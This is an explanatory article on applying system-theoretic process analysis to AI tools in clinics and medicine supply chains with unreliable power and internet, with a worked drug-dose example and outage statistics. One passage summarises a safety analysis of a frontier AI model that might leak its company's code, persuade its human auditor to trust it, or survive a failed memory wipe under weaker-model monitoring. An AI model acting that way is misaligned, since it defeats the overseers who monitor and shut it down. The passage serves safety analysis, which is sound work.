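# System-theoretic process analysis of AI in clinics and supply chains with unreliable power and internet

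## How STPA works and what it assumes about feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could harm people before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the early 2000s for systems in which people and software share the work. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, railways, nuclear plants and Google's computing infrastructure. The analyst draws a diagram of the commands within the system and the information that comes back, then works out how each command could cause harm. A command can come from a person, an organisation or a program, so one diagram can include a nurse, a health ministry and an AI model.

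It is hard to run an AI tool safely in clinics and medicine supply chains with unreliable power and internet. The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, mostly run in data centres, and a clinic reaches them over a data connection, the link. The people who check a tool's output are often at the far end of the same link. During an outage, when power, the link or both are unavailable, the tool may stop, or the checks may stop while the tool keeps running. A hazard control is any measure meant to prevent a hazard or keep it from causing harm, and the practical question is which hazard controls still work in an outage. One objection to using STPA to answer this question is that the method analyses commands and feedback, so it may assume a working channel, which would make it unsuitable.

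### Accidents as failures of control

In older methods of hazard analysis, an engineer lists a system's components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this figure is accurate only if the components work independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. They open with accidents in which nothing broke. Software on the Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using very sensitive sensors on the legs. These sensors also gave false readings when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not account for it, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the planet.

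Leveson's alternative, set out in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (the person, organisation or program in charge) gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. It chooses commands by a rule or procedure that uses its process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process. The lander's software was a controller whose process model showed the craft as landed while it was still in the air. On this view, a broken part is only one of several possible reasons for a bad or missing command.

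Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, trace the idea to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who held that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping its services running.) An outage leaves the controller with its goal and model but no way to affect or observe the process. This is dangerous because the controller can keep making decisions based on an outdated model.

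### The four steps, worked through on a drug dose

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic is treating a sick child. The nurse enters the child's weight, age and diagnosis into an AI tool running on a tablet. The tool suggests a dose, and the nurse gives it. A supervising doctor in the district town sees each case over the internet and can order the nurse to hold or change the dose.

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Here the loss is that the child dies or suffers lasting injury. Then come the hazards. A hazard is a system state that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss, and two are enough for the example:

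- H-1: the child is due to receive, or has received, an amount of the drug outside the recommended range for the child's real weight and condition.
- H-2: the child goes without a dose that the illness requires.

Leveson and Thomas restrict hazards to states that designers can do something about. In their example, bad weather is not a hazard, but an aircraft suffering its effects is. Losing the internet is likewise not a hazard for a clinic that cannot repair the phone mast. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint; for example, the dose must be within the safe range. If prevention fails, a further constraint requires someone or something to catch a wrong dose before it does harm.

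The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The supervisor is at the top and sends "hold" or "change" to the nurse. The nurse gives the dose to the child, whose weight, temperature and response come back as feedback, and the tablet sends the case record up to the supervisor. The tool is harder to place, because a suggestion is not quite an order. Leveson and Thomas describe the same difficulty with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Pilots can adjust its settings but must follow its instructions, so in some respects it controls them. A nurse who nearly always accepts the tool's suggestion is in much the same position, so it seems safer to draw the tool as a controller above the nurse. A wrong choice usually matters little, because a problem that the analyst misses as a faulty command tends to turn up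 in the last step as faulty feedback.

Step three looks for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard because it comes, fails to come, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. For the clinic, the table might look like this:

| Command | Does not come | Comes and does harm | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
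|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool suggests a dose | No suggestion appears when the nurse has no other way to work out the dose (H-2) | The suggestion suits a child of 12 kg when the child weighs 7 kg (H-1) | A corrected suggestion appears after the nurse has given the first one (H-1) | Does not apply |
| Nurse gives the dose | The nurse gives nothing when the illness needs treatment at once (H-2) | The nurse gives more than the range allows (H-1) | The nurse gives the second dose too soon after the first (H-1) | The nurse stops a drip before the full dose is in (H-2) |
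| Supervisor orders a hold | No hold comes when the dose is above the range (H-1) | A hold comes when the dose is right and urgent (H-2) | The hold comes after the injection (H-1) | The hold stays in force after the doctor has settled the question (H-2) |

Each entry has to describe the true situation, because mistaken beliefs are causes and belong to the next step. The analyst also cannot cross out an entry just because a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case method, so the 12 kg entry stays despite the supervisor's review. This rule matters especially in a clinic with a bad connection, because an outage takes away the review.

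The last step is to write loss scenarios: accounts of why an unsafe control action happens, or why a correct command has no effect. Leveson and Thomas sort the causes into groups, and the dose example can supply a case for each:

- The controller fails, perhaps because its power fails. The tablet's battery runs flat halfway through the case.
- The controller's rule or procedure is flawed, or has gone out of date. The clinic's rule is to go ahead if no hold arrives within ten minutes.
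- Another controller sends it a bad command. The nurse follows a wrong suggestion from the tool.
- Its process model is wrong. The supervisor's screen shows no waiting cases, because the record never left the tablet.
- Something goes wrong between controller and process. The supervisor orders a hold, and the message sits on a server.
- The process itself does not respond as it should. The child vomits the medicine.

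According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to stop at single factors and never ask how they combine. A proper scenario connects the factors in a list like this into a sequence of events. For example, a nurse types 12 kg instead of 7 kg, and the link drops before the tablet can send the record. The supervisor sees an empty queue and orders no hold. The clinic's rule treats ten minutes of silence as consent, so the nurse injects a dose meant for a much heavier child. The typing error starts the sequence, but the rule about silence allows the wrong dose to be given, and that rule is the easiest part to change.

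### Missing, late and wrong feedback

STPA does not assume that feedback channels are reliable. An arrow in an STPA diagram means only that the design includes some mechanism for sending the information. "Do not confuse controllers and control actions with obedience," Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook. They apply the same warning to feedback, so their diagram of air traffic control does not assume that the radios work.

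The STPA handbook attributes flawed process models mostly to bad feedback. The information may be incorrect, or the controller may misread or ignore correct information. Feedback may also arrive late, never arrive or be missing from the design. It lists causes such as lost communication, transmission errors, messages that arrive out of order and sensors without power, and covers the same problems for commands sent down from the controller. The standard control-loop diagram in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* labels missing feedback, feedback delays and missing communication between controllers. The handbook also describes the problem of a controller that falls back on a default value when no feedback comes. In a clinic, this could mean assuming that the doctor agrees because no hold has arrived.

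A delayed command can be more dangerous than a lost one. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb-bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the lock held it open. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the old command took effect and the door killed the worker. A message queued during an outage can cause harm in the same way if it is delivered when the link returns. An instruction to double a dose may be right when it is sent at nine in the morning but dangerous when it arrives at three in the afternoon, if somebody else has already doubled the dose.

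STPA also needs scenarios for when power returns. TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, starts up with values that suit a plane on the ground, even if a pilot reboots it in the air. Devices also miss any input that arrives while they are off. Similarly, a clinic's tablet could restart with the previous child's weight still on the screen.

In practice, STPA seems most useful for analyzing feedback. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, observes that software developers usually design the command path carefully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 case involving a Google program that reduced the computing quotas of services that seemed to use less than their share. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and calculated a matching cut. The cut was delayed for several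 weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody had arranged for anyone to be notified. The cut went through and caused a significant outage.

### One outage, many missing arrows

A weaker form of the objection is easier to defend. Analysts usually draw a single, fixed control structure and examine its arrows one at a time, but an outage removes many of them at once.

Step three of STPA examines commands one at a time, and *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes a separate table of contexts for each command. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to label each arrow in the diagram with the information it carries and to leave out the wire, bus or radio. This keeps the diagram readable, but it omits the physical links, which matter in a blackout. For example, the case record, the hold order and a nurse's question to the doctor appear as three arrows even though all three depend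 on the same phone mast in the village.

Writing about the nuclear industry, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* that analysts using STPA usually don't consider backup equipment until the last step. They think this may make it harder to find common-cause failures, where one event disables several controls at once.

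STPA allows the analyst to consider common-cause failures, and one of the handbook's opening cases is an example. In a 2013 aircraft incident, a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned and began to smoke. A system of valves and fans should have cleared the smoke, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the valves and fans. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds on an extension by Thomas in which the analyst also tabulates combinations of the values in a controller's process model. One of those values could be whether the link is up or down. Because each table covers a single controller, it can show what the supervisor should do when the link is down, but not that the nurse, the tablet and the supervisor all lose the link at once.

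To account for changes of operating mode, Leveson and Thomas ask analysts in an appendix to track the mode of the process, the mode of the automation, who is in command of the automation, and what the display shows. Their example is Air France flight 447, where ice blocked a speed probe and the autopilot switched itself off, while the flight control system kept running in a mode without stall protection. A dosing tool also changes mode when it switches from a large remote model to a small one on the tablet, and a busy nurse might not notice.

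Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, go further. They extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour or structure while running. The diagram then has two parts: the system that does the work, and the managing system that reconfigures it. The analyst sorts each possible change by how far anyone can vouch for its safety in advance:

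| Type of change | Meaning | In the dose example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect any safety function | The tablet dims its screen to save power |
| I | The system picks from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | The tablet shows only a fixed dose table that is right for every patient the clinic treats |
| II | The options are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must confirm before it switches | The tool goes on suggesting doses without review, but only for children whom the nurse has weighed that day |
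| III | Nobody can list the options, or show them to be safe, in advance | The tool works out a new procedure for itself |

The dose column is an illustration. Diemert and Weber tried their method on three systems from the research literature, so the evidence for it is a demonstration on paper. Its most useful idea for clinics is that whatever decides the system is offline is also a controller, with a process model that can be wrong. For example, a link that sends data but receives none may look healthy on the tablet. Diemert and Weber study changes that a system initiates, whereas an outage is forced on it. But an outage can lead the system to initiate a change of its own, by switching to a fallback designed for when something it depends on is missing.

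Shorthill and colleagues combine STPA with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from one failure to the combinations of events that would be enough to cause it. They demonstrate the method on a digital system for shutting down a reactor. In the clinic, the failure at the top of the tree might be "nobody remote checks the dose". If the supervisor and an automatic dose checker both depend on the link, the tree shows that losing the link is enough to remove both checks.

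The weaker claim therefore fairly describes common practice, but the method itself does not have this limit. Analysts can correct the practice with little work by writing beside every arrow what it needs (mains power, battery, link, remote server), striking out all the arrows that share a need, and repeating the last two steps with what remains.

### Evidence for the method, and complaints about it

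The most quoted evidence comes from Google. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot there. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and the company judged that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made that judgement with hindsight and no comparison group, but the benefit is still large for so little labour. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that later analyses took weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of scenarios, although that count doesn't show how many accidents were avoided.

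Kim's lecture slides on subsea engineering cite an older case, described in a 2006 account, in which two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system after the standard methods had already been used. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. The extra scenarios are easy to believe, since methods that search for broken components will not find the Mars Polar Lander's problem. The perfect record deserves more suspicion, because Leveson and Thomas wrote the STPA manual and refer readers to presentations at the method's own workshops.

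Critics object that STPA gives no probabilities, so a clinic that can afford only one repair cannot use it to find the most likely scenario. Leveson and Thomas reply that software does not fail at random like a worn valve, that people are very bad at guessing the odds of unusual events, and that they have seen real projects dismiss plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. In the 2013 case, the battery maker had estimated that cell venting would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Mylius adds that data on the risks of frontier AI are sparse. These are good reasons to distrust an invented error rate for a dosing model, but a clinic can estimate the odds of a power cut by recording outages in a notebook, and those figures belong next to the scenarios.

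The other standing complaint is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Google's experience supports this. Holthaus found that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop on the whole method came, and most attendees never went on to analyse their own system. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, offers a more structured procedure for the last step but acknowledges that it has more steps and rules, which take longer to teach.

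Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA with a few weeks of study. Few rural clinics employ such a person, but a ministry or software vendor could, and much of an analysis can be reused from one site to the next. The diagrams can also be small. A typical one at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. Holthaus shows one with four, and the team noticed a missing feedback path as soon as they had drawn it. The dose example also has four boxes.

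### Software that contains a language model

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to systems built around language models. Mylius analyzes a model that does research tasks inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. The other controllers include a weaker model that monitors it, a human auditor, the software that passes work between them, and the team that can shut everything down. One unsafe control action is that the team shuts the system down too late after an attempted leak. In the loss scenario behind it, people delay the shutdown because they want to finish the work for commercial reasons. In another scenario, the model persuades the auditor to trust it. In a third, the software orders a wipe of the model's memory, the wipe fails, and no feedback reveals the failure. None of the four scenarios that Mylius develops involves a lost connection.

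*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that help with safety analysis. Its diagram shows the language model, a layer that validates the output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and the engineer on call. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same four steps to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. All three works treat the AI model as another controller, and this approach applies directly to the clinic. The dosing tool's process model is roughly the text it is given. If that text wrongly gives the patient's weight as 12 kg, a better AI model will still calculate the wrong dose.

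Language models can also do some of the analyst's work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them to help draft unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for human engineers. That could ease the shortage of trained people, provided somebody who knows the clinic reads the drafts. The drafts can't account for local details missing from the model's input, such as the doctor's phone and the clinic's tablet depending on the same mast.

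### When a hazard control survives an outage

A system can be in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone is hurt, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss stress this because it gives people time to act. The time to loss is the interval from the start of the hazard to the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. A hazard control survives an outage if it still acts within the time to loss and its fallback creates no hazard worse than the one the control was meant to prevent.

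The supervisor's review is a link-dependent control, meaning that it needs the link at the moment it acts. If the nurse injects a drug with irreversible effects five minutes after accepting the suggestion, an outage that covers those five minutes stops the review from preventing harm. If the drug is a course of pills that does harm only after several days, the review could still prevent that harm after a night without a connection. A dose limit stored on the tablet is a local control, which works with only what is on site, so it needs a charged battery but no link. A long time to loss helps only if somebody learns that the loss is approaching. Google's quota program allowed weeks to act, but nobody knew there was a problem.

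Well-meant designs go wrong in the fallback. Under the ten-minute rule, a wrong dose goes through if the doctor does not respond, so the rule fails to prevent H-1. The cautious-looking alternative, giving no dose without review, prevents H-1 but allows H-2, which may well be worse for a child with a fast-moving infection. A middle course would let the nurse go ahead without review when the suggestion agrees with a printed table for the child's measured weight, and have the nurse make a phone call or refer the child when it does not. This handles both hazards better, as long as the table is right and the scale does not run on mains power.

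## How often power and links fail, and how long a control can wait

A control that depends on the link, such as the supervising doctor's review, can work despite an outage only if the link returns within the time to loss. A clinic therefore needs to know how long its outages last, but that information is scarce. Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings*, reviewed 44 studies and listed unreliable electricity and internet among the common problems. A clinic can't tell from this whether to prepare for outages of two minutes or two days.

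### Electricity at health facilities

*Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, March 2026) reports that about 433 million people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries depend on health facilities with no electricity, and another 478 million on facilities with an unreliable supply. At least 15% of facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and only half of the region's hospitals have a reliable supply. These estimates come from a 2023 report by the World Health Organization, the World Bank and two energy organisations.

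Much of what is known about reliability comes from staff recall. For example, Vinci and colleagues describe a survey question about whether the power failed for more than two hours on any day in the past week. Staff at a clinic that loses power for 90 minutes every day would answer no.

Sensors give better data on outages. *On the path to sustainable health electrification* (Wall, Osunmuyiwa and colleagues, 2024) used small battery-backed sensors, plugged into wall sockets, to time outages at 15 public health facilities in Sierra Leone. Vinci and colleagues collect similar measurements from three other countries. The Kenyan and Nigerian figures come from a 2019 analysis of data from vaccine refrigerators that log their own power supply.

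| Where | Measured over | Outages per day | Length of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 93 facilities | 18 months | 2.05 | Median 6.0 minutes |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 25 facilities | 29 months | 0.67 | Median 13.1 minutes |
| Kenya, 210 facilities | 18 months | 1.33 | Median 1.2 minutes |
| Princess Christian Maternity Hospital, Sierra Leone | May 2023 | 3.4 | Mean 74 minutes |
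| The same hospital | August 2023 | 2.2 | Mean 43 minutes |

The hospital's figures follow from Wall and colleagues' monthly totals, which were 106 outages and 130 hours without power in May, and 68 outages and 49 hours in August. Wall and colleagues suggest hydropower as a plausible reason for the difference. Sierra Leone's main hydroelectric plant supplies 40 to 50 megawatts in the wet season and only 10 to 15 in the dry season. Their comparison of all 15 facilities covers six weeks of July and August, so it probably makes the facilities on the grid look better than they would over a full year.

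Even in those six weeks, the time without power varied widely between facilities. Ola During Children's Hospital, which has a grid connection, two generators and its own solar panels, lost power for about two minutes a day. Bonthe Government Hospital, on an island, was without power for more than 18 hours a day. It has an ageing solar system and two generators that it often can't afford to fuel. Bonthe and Lakka Government Hospital both had between 2.0 and 2.5 outages a day, but Lakka's added up to less than an hour, so counting outages would not have shown how much worse Bonthe's were.

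Even when the power is on, the voltage can be too low to run equipment. At Wellington, a community health centre in Freetown, the voltage was outside the recommended range for almost 13 hours a day and sometimes fell to 127 volts on a 230-volt system. The health officer there told the researchers that the grid supply couldn't turn on a fan or a computer. In Nigeria only 27% of the sensor readings were within 10% of the proper voltage. Outage figures alone therefore understate how often a desktop computer is unusable, though many phone and tablet chargers tolerate low voltage.

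The newest survey, Jabin and Nyatuka's *Assessing the feasibility of solar-powered digital health infrastructure* (2026), covers 12 Kenyan facilities chosen because they suited a solar-power programme. Ten reported frequent outages, seven of them daily or nearly so, and five had no working backup. Three reported a fairly stable supply, so at least one facility reported both frequent outages and a fairly stable supply. *Health commodities logistics management information system performance at public health facilities* covers the Amhara region of Ethiopia, where 98 of the surveyed facilities had electricity on the day of the visit and 28 of those had an interruption during it.

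Across low- and middle-income countries, facilities on the main grid lose power for between 50 and 4,600 hours a year, or from under 1% to more than half of the time, according to *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for implementing on-site hospital solar power*. That range is too wide for a designer to rely on an average when planning for a particular clinic.

### Internet connections

There is less data on clinics' internet connections. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, counts people online, not clinics. According to ITU (2025), 74% of the world's population is online, but only 23% of people in low-income countries are. These figures don't show whether clinics are connected, since a nurse with a data plan may work in a clinic without internet, and a nurse without one may work in a clinic that has it.

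*Assessing Internet Quality Across Public Health Centers in Indonesia* (Aisyah, Setiawan and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from 10,378 of the country's 10,382 public health centres, collected between November 2022 and March 2023. About 7% had no internet, 14% had limited access, and 8% lacked round-the-clock electricity. In Papua, almost half had no internet. The internet categories come from a score that includes each centre's computers and backup power as well as its link.

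Elsewhere the coverage is much worse. In the Amhara survey, 42% of facilities had internet, and often not in the pharmacy. *Healthcare facility readiness and availability for hypertension and type 2 diabetes care* found that 98% of the facilities studied in the Puno region of Peru had mains electricity, but only 20% had Wi-Fi or cable internet. Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, the chief digital adviser at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, told TechAfrica News (2026) that more than half of Africa's health facilities "are not yet connected to power or to the internet". It is unclear how many of these lack power and how many lack internet, but the estimate that 15% or more have no electricity suggests that most are missing internet.

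Most countries have no map of connectivity at their health facilities. In September 2026, The Gambia became the first country to share the locations of its health facilities for a global connectivity map, according to UNICEF's *The Gambia puts its health facilities on the map* (2026). A health worker at one of the centres UNICEF visited said its connection is now "dormant".

None of these surveys gives a distribution of outage lengths like those from the power sensors. Jabin and Nyatuka found frequent connection interruptions at their Kenyan sites. In *Evaluation of Health Management Information System data quality and information use*, a worker in the Ethiopian town of Jimma describes a facility whose internet had been down for a month, so staff had to go to the town health office to enter their monthly report. The worker blamed frequent internet and telephone interruptions on a budget shortage.

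### Why power and the link fail together

A message from a clinic to a doctor passes through several machines, each with its own power supply. The tablet has a battery. The router usually runs on the clinic's mains power and stops when that fails, unless it has a battery too. The signal then goes to a phone mast, and from there over fibre or radio to the rest of the network. The mast can keep running on batteries or a generator for a while. A nurse may therefore have a fully charged tablet but no link.

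The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after midday Spanish time on 28 April 2025, and the whole chain lost mains power. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many of the world's sites, saw internet traffic from Portugal drop by about half at once and then keep falling, to roughly 90% below normal within five hours. Traffic from Spain was down about 60% at first and about 80% later. The sudden drop fits home and office routers losing power. The slow decline fits phone masts running down their backup batteries, and mobile service did fail across much of both countries, though some people's phones must also have gone flat. The delay could mislead clinic staff, since a nurse who finds the phone still working ten minutes into a blackout could easily conclude that it will keep working.

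Wealthy countries with steady grids may be worse prepared for power cuts than countries where the grid fails every day. According to TechAfrica News, phone operators in sub-Saharan Africa rely heavily on diesel generators, so a local power cut there doesn't necessarily shut down a phone mast. But the mast then depends on fuel deliveries, and a flooded road or fuel shortage could stop both the mast and the clinic's own generator in the same week.

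Lack of money is another common-cause failure, and batteries don't help with it. Some facilities in Lesotho lose electricity because they can't pay for more prepaid units, especially in winter when heating uses them up, according to *From disease specific to universal health coverage in Lesotho*. Such a facility may well run out of mobile data too. Lesotho's planners chose laptops that last a full working day and supplied power banks that keep a mobile Wi-Fi router charged for seven days, but the router still needs a working mast.

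When parts tend to fail at the same time, a chain that needs all of them works more often, but backups help less. Suppose a message needs the router, the mast, the fibre and the remote server, and each works 95% of the time. The whole chain works only 81% of the time (0.95⁴) if they fail independently, but 95% of the time if they always fail together. Two phone networks that are each down 10% of the time would both be down only 1% of the time if they failed independently, but up to 10% if they share a mast or a fibre route. In The Gambia, much of the fibre backbone follows a single river corridor, and UNICEF warns that this leaves the network dependent on a few routes, so a second SIM card may add very little there.

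### The chance that the link stays down too long

Designers can use these figures in a short calculation. Let A be the fraction of time the link is up, D the average length of an outage, and T the time to loss. Suppose a hazard starts at a random moment. The control is certain to fail if the link is down at that moment and stays down throughout T.

The chance that the link is down when the hazard starts is 1 − A. For the second part, assume that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution. This means that a link which has been down for an hour is exactly as likely to return in the next minute as one that failed a second ago. The time still to wait then has the same average, D, however long the outage has already lasted, and the chance of waiting longer than T is exp(−T/D). Multiplying the two gives:

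P = (1 − A) · exp(−T/D)

Suppose a clinic's link is up 90% of the time and its outages average four hours. If the time to loss is 15 minutes, P is 9.4%, almost the same as the chance that the link is down at all. If the time to loss is 24 hours, P falls to 0.025%, or one hazard in 4,000. A second clinic also has 90% uptime, but its outages average two minutes and come about every twenty minutes. Its P at 15 minutes is only about 0.006%, so the risk at the first clinic is about 1,700 times as high despite the same uptime. A supplier's promise of "90% availability" is therefore not enough to estimate P without knowing how long outages last.

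The maternity hospital in Freetown is a more realistic example. The example assumes that the hospital's link fails whenever its power does, as it would if the router had no battery. With a time to loss of 15 minutes, P is about 14% in May and 5% in August. With a time to loss of four hours, P is 0.67% in May and 0.026% in August. P is therefore about three times higher in May for the fast hazard and 26 times higher for the slow one, so a control that looks safe in a wet-season trial may not be safe in April.

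These figures are also optimistic, because they count a control as working if the link comes back even for a moment. The message still has to reach someone, and that person has to read the case, decide, and get an answer back before T runs out. If this takes ten minutes of a 15-minute time to loss, the link has only five minutes to return. P barely changes for four-hour outages, going from 9.4% to 9.8%, but for two-minute outages it rises from 0.006% to 0.8%, about 150 times as high. A widespread outage also creates a queue for remote help because everyone needs it at once, as happened with robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

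A battery that keeps the link alive for the first B hours of each power cut makes link outages rarer but, under the exponential assumption, no shorter on average. The link stays up through cuts shorter than B, but when a longer cut drains the battery, the link is still down for D hours on average. If power cuts average four hours, an eight-hour battery would reduce the link's downtime from 10% to about 1.4%, provided the battery is full at the start of every cut. That condition is often not met. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, nLine's *Healthcare electrification* reports facilities that sometimes had eight or more interruptions in a single day, which leaves little time to recharge.

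### Very long outages

The measurements don't support the exponential assumption, although it simplifies the algebra. In the Congolese data, the median outage lasted 13.1 minutes and a quarter of outages lasted longer than 81 minutes. If outage lengths were exponential with that median, a quarter would last longer than about 26 minutes.

Kenya is a more extreme case. The median outage there was 1.2 minutes, but 68% of the monitored refrigerators had an outage of more than 48 hours, as did 92% of those in Nigeria, according to a summary on TechNet-21, a forum for people who work on immunisation. If outage lengths followed an exponential distribution with Kenya's median, the mean would be under two minutes and a two-day outage would essentially never happen. The median is low because brief flickers are so common, and it doesn't reflect the long outages that spoil vaccines.

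Long outages matter more than their number suggests, because a hazard that starts at a random moment is more likely to fall within a long outage than a short one. For example, a clinic might record twenty one-hour outages and one 52-hour outage in a 30-day month. The link would be down for 72 of 720 hours, or 10%, and the average outage would last about 3.4 hours. The chance that a hazard starts during an outage with more than T left to run is the total time by which individual outages exceed T, divided by the length of the month. This result is exact for that month and requires no assumption about the distribution of outage lengths.

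| Time to loss | P from the notebook | P from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 4 hours | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| 24 hours | 3.9% | 0.009% |

The formula is as good as the notebook for the fast hazard, but it understates the risk of the 24-hour hazard by a factor of more than 400. An eight-hour battery would prevent all twenty short outages, though this clinic would still be offline for 6% of the month.

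Something like this happened at Waterloo, another community health centre in Sierra Leone. It lost power on 28 July 2023 because it couldn't pay the electricity bill or buy fuel for its generator, and it was still without power when the study period ended on 31 August. Wall and colleagues reasonably left this outage out of their averages, because they wanted to measure the quality of the supply, and their figure for Waterloo was 6.63 hours a day without power. Putting the published averages into the formula gives a chance of at most about 0.02% that a hazard coincides with a full day without electricity. Over the six weeks of the study, the real chance was about three in four. Designers who borrow reliability figures therefore need to check which outages the researchers left out.

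So the notebook is better than the formula wherever a clinic has one, but a month of records can't contain a five-week outage, and there's a good chance that any short log will miss an outage that happens once a year. For slow hazards, it seems wiser to assume that the link will at some point be down for longer than T, and to decide in advance what the staff will do then.

### Hazards that come with the outage

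The formula also assumes that hazards start at random moments, whether or not the link is up. In a clinic, the outage itself may cause the hazard, for example by stopping an oxygen concentrator or putting out the lights while a nurse is drawing up a drug. Outages interrupted the use of electronic records at eight of the 12 facilities that Jabin and Nyatuka studied, so staff may have to work from memory or from a week-old paper file.

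If a dangerous mistake is five times as likely per hour when the link is down as when it is up, then at 90% uptime, 36% of these mistakes fall within outages, instead of 10%. For four-hour outages and a time to loss of 15 minutes, this raises P from 9.4% to about 34%. If outages cause every hazard of a given kind, P is 94% and no longer depends on A.

The factor of five is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real one for mistakes with an AI tool. Vinci and colleagues cite a study in Ghana which estimated that the risk of death in a facility rose by 43% for each day on which the power was out for more than two hours. This is only an association, and facilities with many outages may be poorer in other ways that raise the risk of death. But it would be odd to assume that a ward is no more dangerous during an outage, as the formula does.

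Some of the interruptions nLine recorded were regular shutdowns to save generator fuel. A clinic that knows its power will go off at ten every night can send the day's difficult cases to the supervisor at nine.

### When measurements go missing

The controls discussed so far need one message to arrive in time. Some remote controls need a steady supply of measurements. For example, a program in a distant hospital might track a sick newborn's oxygen level and prompt the nurse when to adjust the flow. The program's process model gets worse with every reading it misses. A well-known result limits how many readings it can lose and still work.

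*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli et al., 2004) studies the Kalman filter, a standard estimation method. At each step the filter predicts the state of a process from a mathematical model, then corrects the prediction if a measurement arrives. The paper assumes that each measurement arrives with the same probability, p, independently of the others.

In one dimension, suppose any error in the estimate grows by a factor a at each step without a measurement, so the squared error grows by a factor a². When a measurement arrives, it brings the error back down to a limited size. A measurement fails to arrive with probability 1 − p, so on average the old squared error carries over to the next step multiplied by (1 − p) · a². The expected squared error stays bounded if this product is below 1, because the old error fades, and grows without limit if the product is above 1.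 Measurements therefore have to arrive with a probability above 1 − 1/a² to keep the expected squared error bounded.

For an error that grows by 20% per step (a = 1.2), the threshold is about 31%. A program that receives half of its readings is above the threshold, but if it receives only a fifth, its expected squared error grows by about 15% per step. Even then, readings still arrive regularly and the estimate is good on most days. The average squared error grows because of rare, long gaps. After twelve missed readings in a row, an error is nearly nine times its original size. For processes with several interacting quantities, Sinopoli and colleagues could in general give only a lower and an upper bound on the threshold.

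If a is less than 1, there is no threshold because errors shrink by themselves, and the estimate stays bounded even if no measurement ever arrives. If a is exactly 1, errors neither grow nor shrink, and any arrival probability above zero is enough to keep the estimate bounded.

A clinic with 90% uptime is far above the 31% threshold, but its expected squared error can still grow without bound because lost readings come in blocks. Suppose the program takes a reading every hour, the error grows by 20% an hour without one, and outages last four hours on average. Once the link is down, the chance that it is still down an hlater is 0.75, and the squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 in that hour. The product of the two is 1.08, and the expected squared error has no bound when this product is above 1. Outage length therefore matters more than uptime, as it does for the time to loss. Outages would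 have to average less than about 3.3 hours to keep the error bounded, and raising uptime to 99% by making four-hour outages less frequent would not help.

A sick child's condition doesn't follow linear equations. Temperature and oxygen level can't grow without limit, so an "unbounded" error in a clinic means that the estimate has become worthless, which can happen well before the error in the mathematical model approaches infinity. A bounded error isn't necessarily safe either. When a vaccine refrigerator loses power, its temperature drifts towards room temperature and stays there. A remote program could predict this accurately with no readings, and the vaccines would still spoil. The threshold concerns only knowing the state of a process, which doesn't help if commands can't get through.

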